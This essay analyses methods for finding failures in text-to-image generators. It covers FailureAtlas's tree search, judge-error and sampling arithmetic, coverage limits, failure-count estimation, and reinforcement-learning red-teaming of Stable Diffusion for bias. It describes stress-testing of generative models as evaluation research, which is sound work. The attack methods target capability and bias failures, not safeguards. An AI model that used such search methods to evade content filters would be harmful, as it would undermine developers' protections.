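Pruning also explains why two attributes seem easier than one. The third layer contains only attributes that had each passed on their own with the same entity, so the search had already removed most of the difficult ones.

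The search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 required about 11 million images, which would take 127 days on a single graphics card at one image per second. The search on SDXL Turbo required 26 million, but each image took one denoising step instead of 50, so exhaustive testing is much more practical for fast generators.

### How judge errors affect the counts

To check the judge, Chen and colleagues generated five images for every entity and every attribute and compared the judge's answers with human judgments. The answers matched for 96% of entities. For attributes, the match rate is 84% in the main text and 86% in the appendix.

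These figures allow a rough estimate of how often judge error alone would turn a perfect node into an error slice. Suppose every image is correct, and the judge independently rejects 4% of the entities and 16% of the attributes. The result depends on how scoring combines the judge's answers. Averaged scoring counts each answer separately, while all-correct scoring accepts an image only if the judge accepts every entity and attribute in it.

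| Prompt | Expected score, averaged | Chance of an error slice | Expected score, all-correct | Chance of an error slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity alone | 96% | under 0.1% | 96% | under 0.1% |
| One attribute | 90% | 0.8% | 81% | 35% |
| Two attributes | 88% | 1.4% | 68% | 87% |

With 86% agreement on attributes, the chances under all-correct scoring fall to 26% and 78%, which would still make the counts nearly meaningless. But the paper's definition describes averaged scoring, and one of its examples supports that reading. A prompt about the colours of a clock and its background had a success rate of 57%. 25 all-or-nothing verdicts can't produce that rate, since the closest possible rates are 56% and 60%, but 43 matching answers out of 75 can.

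Independent errors would therefore create few false error slices among perfect nodes, but a judge's errors tend to repeat. Some attributes, such as temperature, are hard to see in any picture. If the judge recognises an attribute in only half of the correct images, a node with that attribute has an expected score of about 73%, however good the generator is. Each attribute appears with about 390 entities on average, so one such attribute could produce hundreds of false error slices in the second layer.

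The calculation also wrongly treats disagreement as a false-alarm rate. Suppose people find the attribute in 60 of 100 images and disagree with the judge on 16 of the 100. If the judge wrongly rejected all 16, its false-alarm rate is 16 out of 60, or 27%. If the judge wrongly accepted all 16, its false-alarm rate is zero, but it missed 16 of the 40 failures, or 40%. Agreement is 84% in both cases. To estimate how many of the 247,430 error slices are real, people need to check a random sample of them.

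Averaged scoring also causes missed failures. If the entity is always right, a prompt with one attribute reaches 80% when the attribute is right in only 60% of images. With two attributes, a node can pass even though most of its images don't match the prompt, because one attribute can be wrong in 60% of images if everything else is correct.

### Chance near the 80% threshold

Even with a perfect judge, 25 images are too few to classify a node near the threshold reliably. If an entity on its own has a true success rate of 85%, the chance of 19 or fewer correct images is

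$$\sum_{i=0}^{19}\binom{25}{i}\,0.85^i\,0.15^{25-i}\approx 0.16$$

So about one in six such nodes becomes an error slice by chance. The opposite mistake is also common, since an entity with a true rate of 75% has a 38% chance of passing.

Chen and colleagues argue that 25 images are enough because further images change the average success rate by less than 0.6 percentage points. But each new image can change a running average less as the sample grows. One more image can't change an average over 25 by more than 4 points, even if that average is far from the true rate. At a true rate of 80%, the standard error for a single-question node with 25 images is 8 points.

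The effect on the totals depends on how many nodes have true rates near 80%, which the paper doesn't report. The average entity has about 9,700 nodes in its part of the tree, and pruning can remove them all because of one unlucky set of 25 images in the first layer. Generating another 100 images for each entity that scored between 70% and 90% would take little compute compared with the rest of the search.

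### What the tree can't express

Chen and colleagues found that their vocabulary covers 89.6% of the entities and 90.6% of the attributes in HRS-Bench, a benchmark for image generators. It covers 92.0% of the entities and 90.8% of the attributes in TIFA's prompts. Coverage was similar for COCO and T2I-CompBench, but some of the vocabulary came from those two, so they are a weaker test.

A vocabulary that covers 90% of the words fully covers far fewer than 90% of the prompts. If each word has an independent 90% chance of being in the vocabulary, a prompt with two entities and two attributes has only a 66% chance of having all four covered. The tree would exclude that prompt anyway, because it allows only one entity.

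This rules out relations between objects. The vocabulary includes actions, so FailureAtlas can test a person bending down, but not a cat fighting fish, the failure that SAGE found. SAGE would be unlikely to find the grey camera, because its classifiers check only for the main object.

Adding relations would require far more images. The 758 entities form about 574,000 ordered pairs, and 20 relations such as "chasing" or "under" would give 11.5 million prompts before any attributes are added. At 25 images each, that is 287 million images. A language model could filter out implausible combinations, but this could also remove scenes such as a cat teaching a horse to walk, and SAGE found many of its failures in unusual scenes like that.

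Looking for sentences that a text encoder confuses takes less computation than other ways of finding relations worth testing. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) describes giving a language model pairs of sentences that an encoder represents very similarly despite their different meanings, such as "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat". The language model then describes the general types of failure behind the pairs. Testers would still have to generate images, since some failures arise during denoising.

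Testers could measure this gap with Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)*, which has human labels for about 17 generators on the benchmark from Hayes and colleagues. Some of its failure types, including spatial relations, negation and text rendering, are largely or entirely outside FailureAtlas's tree. Testers could count how many of the human-confirmed failures match a node in the tree, and how many of those nodes the search tested.

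### Failures hidden by pruning

The search tested only about 4% of the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12% for SDXL Turbo. Most extensions of a failing prompt probably fail as well, so pruning them saves a lot of work. But they may fail for a different reason. SDXL Turbo often couldn't draw a recognisable screwdriver, so the search never tested whether a coloured background would also change the screwdriver's colour. If developers fix the screwdriver, they need to search that branch again.

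An extra attribute can also make a prompt easier. Chen and colleagues give "a red strawberry" as a possible example, because the colour makes the request clearer, but they consider such cases rare. Averaged scoring can also let a longer prompt pass when the shorter one fails. If the judge recognises a dog in 78% of images, "dog" fails. If it recognises the dog equally often in "a brown dog" and the colour in 98% of images, the longer prompt would pass with an average of 88%, even though the dogs are no better, because the colour is easy to get right.

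### Estimating how many types of failure remain

A search is complete to the extent that it has found the failures that exist, so its completeness can't be calculated from the number found alone. One way to estimate what remains is to draw failures at random and see how often they repeat a known type. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types that appear exactly once:

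$$\hat P_{\text{new}}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of failures in the sample, $f_1$ is the number of types that occur only once, and $\hat P_{\text{new}}$ is the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type. If people sort 200 random failures into 12 types, and six of those types occur only once, the estimated chance is 6/200, or 3%.

More than 3% of the types may remain undiscovered, because many rare types could share that 3%. A related estimate, Chao1, gives an approximate minimum for the number of missing types, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of types that appear exactly twice. If three types appear twice, at least about six more remain. Both estimates depend on how finely people divide the failures into types. "Wrong colour" might be one type, or each colour might be a separate one.

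The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every draw is independent and comes from the same distribution. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because each result changes what it tests next. Suppose a search finds one type of failure early, returns to it 190 times and finds one other type ten times. No type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though the search may have examined only a tiny part of the space. If a search instead avoided everything it had already found, the estimate would be too high, because most types would appear only once.

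FailureAtlas's results have the same problem. The search tests each node once, its predictor favours failures similar to earlier ones, and pruning removes whole branches. Testers could instead draw 1,000 nodes at random from the whole tree, including the branches the search skipped. This would take 25,000 images, about 0.2% of the number used for Stable Diffusion 1.5. People could then confirm and sort the failures, which would also show how often the judge was wrong.

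The resulting estimate would apply only to the tree. To estimate what users might encounter, testers would need a random sample of users' prompts, including those with several objects, relations or text.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated failures

Adaptive searches, such as those that use reinforcement learning, can concentrate heavily on a few inputs. In reinforcement learning, a program chooses words for a prompt, receives a reward when the image is bad, and learns to choose words that bring higher rewards. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The program filled gaps in 21 sentences with a personal attribute, a profession and a place, as in "a unique scientist brainstorming new ideas in a corporate office".

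The researchers tried two rewards. One used 1,000 human ratings of the images for bias and quality, and the other measured the mismatch between CLIP's encodings of the image and the prompt. The program learned similar behaviour from both, so the researchers conclude that CLIP can replace human raters. But the program had so few words to choose from that two quite different rewards could easily favour the same combinations.

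The paper's method, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the future reward of each choice and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The paper reports counts of 85 for DQN and 31 for random search, and treats them as numbers of failures. But the follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024), labels a similar row "Max Count", so the 85 may be how often DQN chose its most frequent combination, not how many different failures it found.

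The follow-up compares DQN with PPO and A2C, two methods that learn a probability for each choice and sample from those probabilities. GPT-4o now provides the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a method spreads its choices, and an entropy of $H$ bits corresponds to using $2^H$ combinations equally often.

| Method | Most frequent choice | Entropy | Equivalent number of combinations | Total reward |
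|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 812 times | 1.67 | 3 | 362,130 |
| A2C | 47 times | 5.60 | 49 | 437,238 |
| PPO | 26 times | 5.95 | 62 | 444,624 |

Sagar and colleagues recommend DQN for finding a single failure quickly, and PPO or A2C for exploring more widely. The smaller of the two vocabularies in their appendix has 64 combinations, so the entropy can be at most 6 bits. If the experiment used that vocabulary, PPO chose almost as evenly as a random search would. PPO also had the highest total reward, so DQN's repetition doesn't seem to have led it to the worst images. The follow-up didn't include a random baseline, and random search might have done about as well as PPO with far less effort.

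DQN's settings also affect how often it repeats itself. In the original experiments, Sagar and colleagues reduced the share of random choices from 100% to 60%, so DQN still explored a lot. The entropy of 1.67 in the follow-up is consistent with DQN making the same choice about four fifths of the time, so the random share was probably much lower there.

The failures were still useful for repairing the generator. The original paper describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on images from DALL·E 3 that included both men and women. Afterward, the ratio of men to women in Stable Diffusion's images fell from 1.65 to 1.16, and the number of images with an unclear gender fell by 43%. The combination that failed most often also changed, from an artist in a research centre to a scientist in a corporate office, so a list of failures can become outdated as soon as developers act on it.

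### Comparing real and generated images

FailureAtlas and the reinforcement-learning searches both start from a list of words. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, start from images instead. They gave the captions of 10,000 real images to four generators and looked for visual features that were rarer or more common in the generated images than in the real ones.

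A sparse autoencoder identified the features. This kind of network describes each image with a few entries from a large dictionary that it learns from the data. Theirs worked on features from DINOv2 and had 32,000 entries, which the researchers call concepts. For each concept $k$, they calculated

$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(E[\xi_k(x')]-E[\xi_k(x)]\big)$$

where $\xi_k$ is the concept's strength in an image, $x$ is a real image, $x'$ is a generated one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. The researchers call a concept suppressed if the value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

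Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents were among the suppressed concepts, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were exaggerated. A tester might never think to list white space as an attribute. All four generators had trouble with it, but only Kandinsky tended to leave out pans. The values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.82 with those for version 2.1, compared with 0.41 for PixArt and 0.46 for Kandinsky. Related generators therefore share many of their weaknesses, so a search on one is a good source of prompts for testing the other.

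A suppressed concept isn't necessarily a failure to follow the prompt. If a real photograph shows a bird feeder but its caption mentions only a garden, a generated picture without a feeder is correct. Bohacek and colleagues also found that vague captions caused some of the largest differences between individual images, while some generated images matched the originals closely because the generator seemed to have memorised a common template. Their method is best for suggesting what to test. A search like FailureAtlas could then include a bird feeder in the prompt and measure how often it appears.

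This approach can't find a concept that DINOv2 or the autoencoder doesn't represent. Bohacek and colleagues also note that 10,000 images may include too few examples of rare concepts. They found larger differences for rare concepts, but chance could explain part of that result, because estimates from fewer examples vary more.

Chen and colleagues found a similar link with rarity. In a million random samples from LAION-2B, the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the entities and attributes that failed tended to be less common. But "badminton" and "sensor" failed despite being fairly frequent, so a lack of examples can't be the only cause. Adding training images of rare concepts and repeating the search would directly test whether rarity causes failures.

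### Closed generators

FailureAtlas could run on a closed generator, but Chen and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights. Evidence from 2026 about closed generators comes from benchmarks such as *ImagenWorld* (Sani et al., 2026), which uses human ratings to test open and closed systems on realistic tasks. Closed systems did best overall, although open models such as Qwen-Image came closer on text-heavy images.

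Cost is the main obstacle to a large search. If a service charged 4 cents per image, 11 million images would cost about $440,000. The first layer alone needs 18,950 images, which would cost about $760. Every generator would get the same 758 prompts in that layer, so the results would be comparable. Testers could then spend the rest of their budget on a random sample of longer prompts to estimate the failure rate without covering the whole tree.
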